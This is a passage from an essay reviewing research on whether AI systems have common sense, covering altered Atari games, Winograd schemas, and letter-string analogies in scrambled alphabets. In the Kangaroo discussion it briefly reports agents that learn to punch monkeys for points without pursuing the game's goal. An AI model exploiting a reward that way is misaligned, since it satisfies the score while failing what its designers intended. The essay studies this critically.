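The network learns rules, called schemas, from these items. A schema predicts one fact about one item in the next frame, using the current state of that item, its close neighbors and the player's action. For example, the paddle will move left if the player presses "left" and the space to its left is empty. All the conditions in a schema must hold for it to apply, but when several schemas predict the same event, any one of them is enough. This lets the network represent events that can have more than one cause.

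The learning program looks for a set of schemas that makes the following sum as small as possible:

share of wrong predictions + C × number of conditions

The constant C determines how much the set is penalized for complicated rules. Finding the best set is impractical except in very small games, so the program adds one schema at a time. It accepts a schema only if the schema makes no false predictions in the training data and accounts for some events that the earlier schemas missed. It then removes any conditions the schema doesn't need.

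The network applies its rules forward to find which rewards it might be able to reach in the upcoming frames. It picks the earliest and works backward from it. For a brick to break, the ball has to reach a certain place, which means it has to leave the paddle in a certain direction, so the paddle has to start moving now. If no possible sequence of events leads to that reward, the network tries the next one. It also searches for ways to avoid losing points, and it plans again after it acts.

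Raising the paddle a few pixels does not harm such a system, because its rule for a bounce depends only on the ball's position relative to the paddle. The network had in fact learned on a smaller version of Breakout than the ones it was tested on.

### How much the designers supplied

A schema network receives labeled objects, which seems to give it an unfair advantage over an agent that receives pixels. Kansky and colleagues anticipated this objection and trained a second A3C agent with 34 extra input layers marking the shape each pixel belonged to and the parts of the paddle. The labels closed about a quarter of the gap between A3C and the schema network with the paddle raised and more than half with three balls, but made no real difference in the other two versions. Vicarious called this a minor improvement, which is fair for two of the four versions, though the scores vary too much for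 the exact fractions to be meaningful.

The labels alone don't explain the schema network's success. Its designers also restricted every rule to items within a fixed distance of each other, and built in the assumption that an item stays where it is unless a rule moves it. The restriction resembles Spelke's contact principle, and the assumption is a crude form of object permanence. Both hold in Breakout, and A3C was given neither.

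The experiment can be read as supporting the core-knowledge explanation, since a system with some built-in knowledge of objects coped with changes that defeated a system without it. But the two systems also differed in how they chose actions. The schema network learned how the game works and planned its moves, whereas A3C learned only which action to take. A planner can adapt to a new layout by working out new moves, so planning may also explain the result. To separate the two causes, the researchers would have needed to test a planner without the assumptions about objects, or an agent that had those assumptions but didn't plan.

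In another test, the researchers trained both systems on a game with randomly placed bricks, where hitting bricks of six colors earned a point and hitting bricks of two others lost a point. They then put the good bricks on one side and the bad ones on the other. The schema network aimed for the good side and averaged 5.8 points. A3C scored −3.8 from pixels and 1.6 with object labels, and showed no preference for either side. No infant could know which colors earn points, because that is an arbitrary fact about this game. The schema network had to learn it, and did well because it had stored the fact in a form it could use for planning.

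Its success also depended on the games having no randomness in how objects moved, because its learning method can't handle training data in which the same situation leads to different results. Later object-based models, including those that learn physics from video, are attempts to relax such limits.

### Easier games, lower scores

Kansky and colleagues wrote that people have no trouble with the altered versions of Breakout, but they didn't test any people. Comparing the AI with people matters because a wall in the middle of the screen might make the game harder for anyone.

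In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Delfosse, Blüml and their coauthors avoided this problem by making games simpler. Their agents failed to cross a road where the cars had stopped. They also failed at Pong, a table-tennis game, when the opponent became easier to beat. These changes make the games easier for people, so it's hard to blame the failures on difficulty.

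Pong suggests how this can happen. The computer's paddle normally follows the ball, so an agent can tell roughly where the ball is by watching its opponent. The agent loses this cue if the opponent stops moving. An agent that depends on it has taken a shortcut, much like the network that relied on rulers beside skin lesions.

In 2026, Delfosse and colleagues rebuilt 45 Atari games to make them easy to alter. They trained agents on 15 of the games using PPO, another common method of reinforcement learning, then tested them on altered versions without retraining. Most of the changes lowered the agents' scores. On several games, scores fell even when the change simplified the task or affected only how the objects looked.

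They measured the damage by comparing the agent's lead over a random player before and after the change:

performance change = (new lead − old lead) / old lead

A result of 0 means the agent kept its whole lead, and −1 means it now does no better than random play. This measure can mislead. In Vicarious' figures for a version of Space Invaders with a single alien, a random player averaged 7.5 points and the schema network 9.7, which gives a performance change of −0.96. The drop may look so large because a game with one alien presumably has few points to win. Delfosse and colleagues warn that some alterations are not meaningful tests because they change the goal or the difficulty. Their Breakout changes include a very small paddle, which would lower a person's score too.

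In Kangaroo, another of their games, agents can fail for a reason that the core-knowledge explanation leaves out. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to climb to her baby while monkeys get in the way. Punching monkeys earns points, and agents can learn to stay on the first floor and punch. If the monkeys are removed, that behavior no longer earns points. Such an agent may also lack an infant's grasp of objects, but the immediate problem is that the score rewarded something other than rescuing the baby.

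Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence that object information helps. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, they kept the usual kind of agent and hid everything on the screen except the relevant objects. The agents coped significantly better with new disturbances and played the ordinary games about as well or better. This is a cleaner comparison than the one with schema networks, because the agent didn't also gain a planner. But hiding the background also removes misleading cues, so the agents may have coped better because they had fewer shortcuts available, without knowing more about objects.

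Even agents that learn a model of the game can represent its objects poorly. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) examined five such models by having each generate its own continuation of the game. In some runs the ball vanished or reversed direction for no reason, and in others a paddle disappeared. Events like these might well surprise a five-month-old infant. The agents trained with these models were still strong players, so a high score at Pong doesn't show that an agent represents the ball as a lasting object.

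### Agents with broader training

All these agents learned the regularities of one game from scratch. A person who plays Breakout has spent years around things that bounce, fall and block one another, and has probably played other games. An agent that has only seen the paddle at one height has no evidence that height doesn't matter. Narrow training data would therefore explain the failure about as well as missing core knowledge does, and more varied training might fix it. Delfosse and colleagues suggest providing that variety by randomly changing a game's rules and appearance during training.

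Broader experience helps agents adapt. In *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (2022), an agent learned from data on 40 Atari games and then practiced on new variants of Atari games. It did much better than an agent that started from scratch, and better than one trained on a single game with 16 times as much data. The Vicarious agents, by contrast, were not allowed to practice on the altered games.

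General models have far broader training still. *AtariBench* (2026), by Huo and colleagues, tested vision-language models, which are LLMs that also take images, on 20 Atari games in runs of 30 seconds. The models included Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, all somewhat behind the best models of December 2026. On 16 of the games, the researchers could also test PPO agents trained only on that game, and these agents came first on 14. General models also do poorly on less familiar games. According to the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the best of fourteen open models, playing without a record of its earlier moves, averaged 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 4 across games from the website itch.io.

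Low scores on unaltered games are weak evidence of brittleness, and they may not reflect missing knowledge either. *See, Symbolize, Act* (2026) reports that vision-language models playing Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders often misidentify objects or fail to carry out precise movements. A model could know that a ball bounces off a raised paddle and still misjudge where the ball is.

FrozenLake is a slower game, which removes some of that difficulty. The player crosses a grid of ice and tries not to fall into holes. *Simulation to Rules* (2025) describes a vision-language model that its developers trained further on 15 variants of the rules and then tested on five new ones. The model had to predict what would happen when the player moved. It was right 94%, 99%, 76% and 59% of the time on the first four new rules, and its scores generally fell as the rules became less like those it had trained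 on. The researchers say the fifth exposed a key limitation in handling entirely new dynamics. This test was easier than A3C's because the model had already trained on altered rules.

The interactive games in the ARC benchmark test general models on unfamiliar rules more directly. For Atari, the obvious test is to take a general model that plays Breakout well and raise the paddle. In October 2026, Delfosse and colleagues said they hoped others would use their software for tests of this kind, which would check whether a model's common sense carries over to altered games.

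## Winograd schemas, a common-sense test that language models passed

Researchers were testing machines for common sense in writing long before LLMs could play video games. One of their tests uses pairs of sentences that differ by a single word:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big," "it" means the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small," "it" means the suitcase. Grammar allows either noun in both sentences, so readers have to use what they know about putting one thing inside another. They usually do this without noticing that they had a choice. Researchers call such a pair a Winograd schema, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In his 1972 example, town councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because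 "they" feared violence or, in the other version, because "they" advocated it.

### Why word statistics were supposed to fail

Hector Levesque proposed the test in 2010, and he, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern described it fully in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012). They wanted it to replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation and can do well by joking and dodging questions.

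A program taking the new test receives one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A rule such as always picking the nearest noun will be right about half the time, because it gives the same answer for both sentences in a pair, while the right answer changes. The designers also ruled out pairs in which the changed word gives the answer away. If women stop taking pills because "they" were pregnant, a reader can tell who was pregnant without understanding the sentence. The designers also rejected an example about a racecar zooming past a school bus, because racecars and speed are often mentioned together in text. They thought schemas without such clues would be "Google-proof", meaning that access to a huge collection of text wouldn't help much.

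Levesque and colleagues expected a successful program to need common-sense knowledge of space, time, physical objects, emotions and social life. They thought the most likely way to supply it was to write it down in a formal language, as Cyc's staff did. They would accept statistical methods if those worked better ("so be it", they wrote), but thought that relying on statistics without any knowledge of the world would go against the spirit of the test.

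The schemas require much more than core knowledge. An infant may partly understand how the trophy and the suitcase fit together, but not why a town council would refuse a permit. So a low score would not have shown that a machine lacked core knowledge in particular.

### From guessing to human scores

The only contest took place in 2016, when six programs tried 60 pronoun problems taken mostly from books. The best program got 58% right. According to the official web page, NYU's *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, the organizers awarded no prize and held no second round. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni joked that it was hard to believe AI would take over the world when it couldn't tell what "it" referred to.

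Within four years, language models were close to human scores. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, collected the results on the standard set of 273 sentences:

| Year | System | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Program based on rules | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Small language models built for the task | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2, with no extra training | 70.7% |
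| 2019 | BERT, trained further on pronoun problems | 72.5% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa, trained further on WinoGrande | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, with no extra training | 88.3% |

People get about 92% to 96% on most sets of schemas.

Programs that reasoned from explicit knowledge were hard to supply with that knowledge. One algorithm solved 84% of the schemas when a person prepared the sentences and supplied the background facts, but under 50% when another program prepared the sentences.

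A language model needs no such preparation. In a common method, the experimenter puts each noun in place of the pronoun and adds up how probable the model finds the words that follow:

score of a noun = sum of log P(word | everything before it), over the words after the noun

If "is too big" is more probable after "because the trophy" than after "because the suitcase", the model has chosen the trophy.

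### WinoGrande

The quick rise made some researchers suspicious. In *WinoGrande* (2019), Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues built a much larger set of about 44,000 questions and tried to remove the shortcuts from the part used for testing. They paid online workers to write pairs of sentences, had other workers check them, and then used a program to filter the pairs.

1. They trained RoBERTa, a language model, on 6,000 of the questions and discarded those questions.
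2. They used the trained model to turn each remaining question into a list of numbers.
3. They trained 64 simple classifiers to predict the answers from these lists. Each classifier learned from a random 10,000 questions and was then tried on the rest.
4. They removed up to 500 of the questions that at least three-quarters of the classifiers got right, and repeated the process until fewer than 500 qualified.

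The filter removed a pair of sentences in which a monkey loved the balls but ignored the blocks because he found "them" exciting in one sentence and dull in the other. A model can solve this pair by matching pleasant words such as "loved" and "exciting." The filter kept a pair in which Robert wakes at nine and Samuel at six, so "he" has less time to get ready for school in one sentence and more in the other.

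About 12,000 questions remained. The best model got 79.1% of the test questions right, against 94% for people. By 2021 another model had reached 91.3%.

The filter had also damaged the set, because it often removed one sentence of a pair and left the other. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the surviving questions had no partner, so a model could answer them correctly using a habit that would fail on the missing sentence. Some questions were also badly written. In one, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths, and the solver has to say which of the two were square, although the question already states the answer.

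### Scores in 2025

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave 200 of the original questions to leading models and checked by hand every question that any model got wrong. They removed five bad questions and counted each model's errors on the other 195. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 3 errors, OpenAI's o1 made 5 at its highest setting, and DeepSeek-R1 made 7. Claude's score of 98.5% is above the usual human range, though people had taken the test with the bad questions left in. Weaker models made more errors, including 39 by Mistral Small.

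Most of the models failed a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it "because it got full of ink". The quoted "it" refers to the coffee, since the pen was already full of ink. The wrong answer, the pen, fits the strong association between pens and ink, which is the kind of cue the designers worried about.

These models are nearly two years old, and the best models of late 2026 probably make even fewer errors. But developers seem to have lost interest in the test. GPT-4, from 2023, still ranks first on LLM Stats' public *Winogrande* leaderboard, with 87.5%.

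### Learned from text, or got around?

One explanation of these scores is that the models learned the necessary knowledge from text. People seldom write that big things don't fit into small ones, but they write about packing, parking and outgrown clothes. A model that predicts such passages well may have learned this rule from them.

Mitchell rejected this explanation in *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* (2021), an essay for Quanta Magazine. In her example, a sports car passed a mail truck because "it" was going faster in one version and slower in the other. A model can answer both versions by associating "sports car" with "fast" and "mail truck" with "slow". She also argued that understanding language requires understanding the world, and that a machine exposed only to language can't gain that understanding. In her view, machines would first need "the primordial principles humans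 are born with". That wording commits her more firmly to inborn knowledge than "perhaps innate", which she wrote elsewhere that year.

Her example breaks the designers' rule about racecars, but sentences like it got into the test. An earlier study found that 37 of the 273 sentences were easy to solve by association. They explain very little of the success, though. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa on WinoGrande and tested it on the original schemas. It scored 89.7% on the full set and 89.5% without the easy sentences.

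They looked for subtler cues by deleting both nouns from each sentence, which left nonsense such as "doesn't fit into because it is too large". The model still picked the right noun 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so there were hidden cues, but 61% is far below 90%. On WinoGrande the figure was only 53%, which suggests that the filter had removed most cues of this kind.

The designers published their schemas on the web, and other researchers quoted them, although the designers had assumed that the answers wouldn't be there. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that RedPajama, a public collection of training text, contains 58.2% of the original set. Some models had therefore probably seen many of the questions.

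Leaks matter less for WinoGrande. Gevers and colleagues found only 1.7% of its validation questions in RedPajama, and models trained on that text did not do significantly better on them, in the statistical sense. With just 22 leaked questions, however, they could easily have missed a modest effect. SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, provides better evidence because its Winograd questions came from a previously unreleased set. By the end of 2021, models had reached about 97% on these questions, roughly the human score. Leaks are unlikely to explain that result, although Mitchell points out that many of the SuperGLUE schemas contain statistical cues.

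Elazar and colleagues also gave a point only when a model got both sentences of a pair right, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. RoBERTa's score on the original schemas fell from 89.7% to 79.4%. Those two figures are consistent only if the model never got both sentences of a pair wrong. It failed about a fifth of the pairs, and in those it chose the same noun both times, as if the changed word made no difference.

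The pairs were designed to expose that failure, but the model did switch nouns correctly in the other four-fifths. People who get 92% of single sentences right must get at least 84% of pairs right, so the model wasn't far behind them on the original schemas. It was far behind on WinoGrande, where it got 58.5% of pairs right, compared with at least 88% for people. On the original test, this objection largely no longer applies to the best models of 2025, since three errors can make at most three pairs wrong.

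In another experiment, Elazar and colleagues took models with no training on schemas and had them choose between "large" and "small" to complete "the trophy is too". Scored by pairs, the models did no better than chance. The researchers concluded that earlier models had learned to solve schemas mostly from thousands of practice examples. GPT-3 is a counterexample, since it scored 88.3% without that training, though its training text included some of the questions.

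Gevers and colleagues rewrote WinoGrande's validation sentences so that the missing noun came at the end. The accuracy of the largest Llama 2 model, from 2023, fell from 78% to 70%, and the other models they tested on the full set also did worse. The same Llama model dropped further, from 88% to 66%, on a sample of 100 original schemas, which had leaked. We would expect this bigger drop if memory had been helping.

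But the researchers changed the scoring along with the wording. In the original version they added up the probabilities of the words after the noun, and in the new one they used the probability of the noun itself. With the new scoring, a model might favor a noun just because it is common. The researchers suspect this accounts for some of the drop. They also didn't test people on the new sentences, and in a sample of 100, only 85 were acceptable to all three annotators.

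If the drop is real, it doesn't fit the core-knowledge explanation well. The reworded questions required the same knowledge, yet scores fell on physical, social, numerical, spatial and temporal questions alike. A model that answers the original correctly and fails the reworded version may have the knowledge but be unable to use it in an unfamiliar form, or it may have answered the original without using that knowledge.

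I think the evidence favors a mixture of shortcuts and knowledge. The systems of 2019 to 2021 benefited from practice examples, leaks and cues, but the cues researchers have measured are too weak to produce scores near 90% by themselves. The models had probably also learned a good deal about sizes, speeds and motives, and applied it unevenly.

### Which prediction failed

Levesque and colleagues predicted that a machine would need common sense to pass the Winograd schema test. Mitchell claimed that a machine can't learn to understand the world from language alone. But RoBERTa and GPT-3 learned only from text and came close to human scores. If common sense requires understanding the world, at least one of the two claims is wrong or too strong.

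Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis and Morgenstern, write that it was a mistake to treat common-sense knowledge as a prerequisite for working out pronouns. That gives up the designers' prediction, and Mitchell's position requires her to do the same. Someone who thinks the models learned common sense from text would keep the prediction and reject Mitchell's claim that the models lack common sense.

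The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. Kocijan and colleagues say he was correct. He was right that programs would pass the test without settling the question of understanding, but he expected engineers to find tricks for this one narrow problem. GPT-3 was a general model that could also translate and write essays, so its score is harder to dismiss as a trick.

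At a 2012 conference, Craig Boutilier asked the designers whether they would be convinced of a system's intelligence if it passed. When language models did pass, they weren't convinced. Changing one's mind about a test is reasonable when someone finds leaks and cues in it, but a critic who does so after every success can never be proved wrong. Mitchell's 2021 claim was especially hard to refute, because if a machine can't learn about the world from language, no score by a text-only model can count as understanding. She later conceded that text contains an enormous amount of information about the world, which makes the claim easier to test.

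A fair version of the test would use new schemas that nobody has put online, give credit only when a machine answers both schemas in a pair correctly, include rewordings that have also been tested on people, and fix the passing score in advance. Kocijan and colleagues doubt that any set of short questions would be enough. In 2022 they suggested that machines might instead read a long document and answer open questions about it, or carry out a new task from spoken or written instructions. LLMs now do both routinely, but people disagree about how to grade the results, a problem Levesque designed his test to avoid.

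## Letter-string analogies in altered alphabets

If abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to? Most people answer pqrt, because the last letter of abc moved one place along the alphabet. Few answer pqrd, although the rule "replace the last letter with d" also fits the example. Hofstadter invented these letter-string puzzles in the 1980s to study analogy without the complications of everyday knowledge. Mitchell holds that common sense rests on abstraction and analogy as well as core knowledge. Letter strings test abstraction and analogy almost in isolation, because the solver has to know the order of the alphabet but nothing about falling objects or other people's goals.

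### How Copycat solves them

In the late 1980s, Hofstadter and Mitchell, then his doctoral student, built a program called Copycat to solve letter-string analogies. It contains a network that links related concepts, including the 26 letters and ideas such as "successor", "rightmost", "group" and "opposite".

1. Many small routines examine the strings in a partly random order. Some notice that b follows a and that c follows b. These discoveries activate the concept "successor", which makes the program more likely to look for other successors.
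2. Other routines describe the change from abc to abd. They may settle on the rule "replace the rightmost letter with its successor".
3. Others match parts of abc with parts of pqrs. The c corresponds to the s, since both are rightmost.
4. Copycat applies the rule to the new string and produces pqrt.

A number called the temperature controls how randomly Copycat explores. It starts high and falls as the program's discoveries begin to fit together, so the program gradually settles on one interpretation. Different runs can give different answers.

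Copycat can also swap a concept for a related one when a rule doesn't fit. Given iijjkk, it can treat each pair as one letter and answer iijjll. The string xyz is harder, because z has no successor. Copycat sometimes treats abc and xyz as mirror images, one at the start of the alphabet and one at the end. It then replaces the leftmost letter with its predecessor and answers wyz.

Copycat's flexibility depends on built-in knowledge. Hofstadter and Mitchell built the order of the alphabet into its network, so the program couldn't use a new alphabet until someone changed the network. An LLM has to learn alphabetical order from text.

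### GPT-3 against the students

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu tested GPT-3 on four kinds of analogy problem: word pairs, letter strings, grids of digits and short stories. They gave the model no training for the task. Some letter strings had complications, such as a reversed order or irrelevant letters in between. Other problems involved applying a change in letters to words, such as working out what "cold cool warm" changes to if p q r changes to p q s.

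GPT-3 did better overall on the letter strings than 57 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. It also matched or beat people on most of the other problems, though people did better on the stories. Webb and his coauthors concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, de Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) replicated the results on the digit grids using the same materials and a different model, the openly available Mixtral-8x7B.

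### A puzzle in a scrambled alphabet

GPT-3's training data contained a huge number of alphabetical sequences, so the model might have continued them from memory. To check, Damian Hodel and Jevin West used the scrambled alphabet xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse in *Response* (2023).

If b f z t changes to b f z n, what does p d i c change to? In the new alphabet, b, f, z, t and n are consecutive, so the last letter has again moved forward one place. The letter after c is s, so the answer is p d i s. A solver who mistakenly used the ordinary alphabet would answer p d i d, and one who simply replaced the last letter with n would answer p d i n.

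GPT-3 did badly when Hodel and West combined this alphabet with larger steps between letters, while people continued to do well. The model could still remove a repeated letter, a task that doesn't depend on the order of the alphabet.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) altered the alphabet by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and made seven alphabets for each of these numbers. They also made alphabets of non-letter symbols. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and gave 263 people recruited online 14 problems each.

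On the simplest problems, people did about as well in the altered alphabets as in the ordinary one. The models' scores dropped, most of all with symbols. Across all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2024), a later paper that Mitchell also worked on, reports that the GPT models got about 60% right on the ordinary alphabet.

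People did much worse when the puzzles had complications. With one complication they got 36% right, and they did substantially worse with symbols than with letters. GPT-3 got 33%, though it didn't do the symbol problems. With three complications, people and models did poorly whatever the alphabet. The evidence that people are robust and GPT models brittle therefore comes mainly from the easy puzzles.

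Lewis and Mitchell also compared the wrong answers. About 39% of people's errors followed some other rule that fitted the example, as did 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. The models sometimes used the ordinary alphabet instead of the one in the question, which very few people did.

### Moving the empty cell

Each digit grid has three rows and three columns, with one cell empty. If the rows are 2 2 2, 5 5 5 and 6 6 followed by a gap, the missing digit is 6. Harder grids combine several patterns. In the original test, the empty cell was always at the bottom right.

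Lewis and Mitchell moved the gap in the grids to a random position. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, and GPT-3.5's fell by almost the same amount. People scored 72% on the original grids and 77% on the altered ones, so the models did better than people on the original version and much worse on the altered one. GPT-4 could find the gap, and correctly gave its position in all nine test cases.

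When Lewis and Mitchell replaced the digits in the grids with symbols, people and models both performed about as well as before. So unfamiliar characters didn't always make the models perform worse. The letter-string problems required learning a new order, but the symbol grids left out the problems that depended on order.

In the story problems, the solver read one story and chose which of two others had a more similar pattern of cause and effect. In one problem, the first story is about a mule that can't reach some pears, and one of the choices is about a girl who can't afford some records. GPT-4 got all 18 problems right when the correct story came first, but only 13 when it came second. People scored 78% in either order. GPT-4's overall score of 86% was higher, but its accuracy depended on the order of the choices, which should make no difference.

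Lewis and Mitchell then rewrote the correct stories so that their sentences no longer paralleled those of the first story. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72%, and people's fell from 78% to 70%. With only 18 stories, the difference between those drops may be due to chance, and the parallel sentences had evidently helped people somewhat too.

### Was it only bad counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, accepted that GPT models failed at analogies in scrambled alphabets but disputed the reason. They argued that a solver has to work out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, which requires counting, and LLMs were notoriously bad at counting. A model might therefore be able to reason by analogy but perform badly because it couldn't count.

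Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) let GPT-4 write and run code. The preprint of their reply shows how the model solved a puzzle in the alphabet above, where q a h v changes to q a h m and the solver has to change k w b f in the same way.

1. GPT-4 wrote code that looked up each letter's position, counting from 0. The first string became 12, 13, 14, 15 and the second became 12, 13, 14, 17.
2. It inferred that the last letter moves forward two places.
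3. It wrote more code to move f two places forward, which gave k w b t, the right answer.

Nobody had told GPT-4 to use code this way. It did about as well as people when it used code, but got 21.7% right without it. A version that had the code tool but was told not to use it got 22.5%. Writing out its reasoning without running code helped somewhat, but GPT-4 still did much worse than people. When Webb and colleagues asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the scrambled alphabet, it was right only 10.8% of the time.

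One group of errors in the preprint supports the counting explanation particularly well. In ten problems, GPT-4 had to extend a sequence with a letter two places further on. It got nine wrong because it assumed a step of one without running code to check, and it got the tenth right when it did check.

Even with code, GPT-4 failed all 20 problems in which it had to repair a sequence by replacing a misplaced letter, although in 16 of them it followed another rule that fitted the example.

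Lewis and Mitchell replied that the puzzles don't require counting positions. A solver only needs to know what "next" means in the new alphabet, not that p is the 21st letter. They had tested this separately, and GPT-4 almost always correctly named the letter before or after a given one. They also objected that counting went against the purpose of letter strings. Hofstadter and Mitchell had ruled out puzzles that depend on arithmetic facts, such as t coming eleven letters after i.

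Their separate test covers only part of the task, though. It tests whether a solver knows what comes after c, but the solver must first work out how t is related to n. GPT-4 was very bad at that when Webb's group asked it directly, so it may often have failed before finding a rule to apply.

The code experiment does support part of the original claim. Once GPT-4 had the order as numbers, it could often find a rule and apply it to a new string. Webb and colleagues also have a reasonable answer to the complaint that the code turned a strange problem into a familiar one. They point out that people solve unfamiliar problems the same way, and that GPT-4 came up with the conversion itself.

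But the model alone was still brittle. The experiment locates the failure in reading the order of an unfamiliar list rather than in analogy, and people can read such an order without a computer. The counting explanation also doesn't cover the effect of story order or the failures on the digit grids, where GPT-4 could find the empty cell but often couldn't fill it correctly.

Neither side's explanation gives much support to Mitchell's claim that AI is brittle because it lacks core knowledge. If GPT-4 failed because it couldn't count to 21, it lacked a skill that children learn from other people. Exact counting isn't part of core knowledge, because the core number system is only approximate. If GPT-4 failed because it couldn't apply an idea from one alphabet to another, it lacked abstraction or analogy, which Mitchell lists separately from core knowledge.

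### Children and secret codes

Adults have had decades of practice with lists and symbols, so Stevenson and colleagues also tested 42 children aged seven to nine at a Dutch school. The children, 62 adults and four LLMs attempted five simple puzzles in each of three alphabets: Latin, Greek, and an invented one made of keyboard symbols. The researchers told the children that the unfamiliar characters were "secret code" letters. The models received the Greek letters as words, such as alpha and beta.

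| | Ordinary alphabet | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

The children made many mistakes but were not brittle, since they did as well with the secret codes as with their own alphabet. GPT-4o did much better than the children on that alphabet but worse than them on the symbols.

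The researchers then checked whether the models could read the lists. Claude 3.5 was good at naming nearby letters in all three alphabets, yet its analogy score fell by about a third from the ordinary alphabet to the symbols. This weakens the counting explanation, at least for this model. Llama had trouble with the symbols on both tasks, which fits the explanation better.

Stevenson and colleagues also tested the models on each rule separately. The models could repeat a letter or symbol in any alphabet. With the symbols, they had trouble stepping backward or moving two places forward, but some could move one place forward.

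Stevenson and colleagues limited the models' answers to ten tokens, the short pieces of text that an LLM reads and writes. This put the models at a disadvantage, because they had no room to work through a puzzle, while the children could take their time. On the other hand, the models saw a worked example that the children didn't.

### Embers of next-word prediction

R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues offer a general explanation for why moving backward should be harder than moving forward in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). They reason that to understand a system, we should ask what problem it was trained to solve. An LLM is trained on autoregression, which means predicting each word from the words before it, so it learns to produce probable text. They therefore expect it to make more errors when the right answer is an improbable string of words, even on a task where probability is irrelevant.

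The procedure for reversing a list of words is the same whatever the words are, but LLMs did better when the reversed list formed a probable sequence. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher 51% of the time when the hidden message was probable text and 13% of the time when it wasn't.

This account fits much of the evidence on letter strings. Runs like i j k l m are common in text, while p d i s is a very unlikely sequence. Stevenson and colleagues suggest that the trouble with predecessors could arise because people recite alphabets forward far more often than backward. McCoy and colleagues also found that models do worse on rare versions of a task. Moving the gap from the end of a grid to the middle may have made the task rarer in this sense, because a puzzle with the gap at the end looks like text to continue.

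McCoy and colleagues' explanation fits other results less well. Repeating an odd symbol also produces improbable text, yet the models did that easily. Perhaps copying is so common in text that the strangeness of the symbols hardly matters, but an explanation that can be adjusted this way needs a stricter test. Researchers could design scrambled alphabets in which some right answers spell common words. If McCoy and colleagues are right, models should do better on those puzzles than on puzzles with the same rule and a meaningless answer. If the problem is bad counting instead, they should do equally well on both.

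The explanation is compatible with Mitchell's claim that LLMs are brittle, and even predicts where they should fail, but it offers a competing cause. A model could have an infant's grasp of objects, number and other minds and still be biased toward producing probable text.

In late 2024, McCoy's group tested whether training a model to reason removes the effect. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* compared o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, with five other LLMs on four tasks: decoding ciphers, reversing lists, translating into Pig Latin, and swapping articles such as "the" with the word next to them. Like the others, o1 was more accurate when the right answer was probable text. It also used more tokens on improbable answers and rare versions of a task, so next-word prediction can make a model use extra tokens even when its answer is right.

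### Reasoning models in 2026

In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five recent models the scrambled-alphabet problems from Webb's group. They tested each model on 600 problems with a step of one place and 600 with a step of two.

| Model | One-place steps | Two-place steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
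| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

The people Webb's group tested got 51.5% of the two-place problems right, and four of the five models did better. GPT-5.4 made almost no errors of any kind. It can't have done much better with the ordinary alphabet, so scrambling the letters no longer reveals any real brittleness in it.

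The other models are harder to judge, because Long and colleagues didn't test them on the ordinary alphabet. Some had strange weaknesses. With two-place steps, Qwen3.8-27B repaired only 3% of broken sequences and GLM-5.3 only 7%. GLM-5.3's overall score also halved when the steps got longer, but people find longer steps harder too.

All the problems used a single scrambled alphabet, and Webb's group had put its problems online, so some models may have seen them in training. That is unlikely to explain everything, since the models had very different scores and GPT-5.4 went from 89.3% correct on the one-place problems at its lowest reasoning setting to 99.2% at its highest. This improvement fits the explanation that earlier models failed partly because they had to answer immediately.

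GPT-5.4's scores are good evidence that a machine can now make analogies between simple letter strings in an alphabet that Copycat could not have handled. However, Long and colleagues used only problems without complications and didn't test alphabets made of symbols, on which the GPT models of 2023 had done worst. A correct answer also doesn't show what rule the model used, a question that Mitchell's group studied with grid puzzles in ConceptARC.

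## Arithmetic word problems with an irrelevant sentence added

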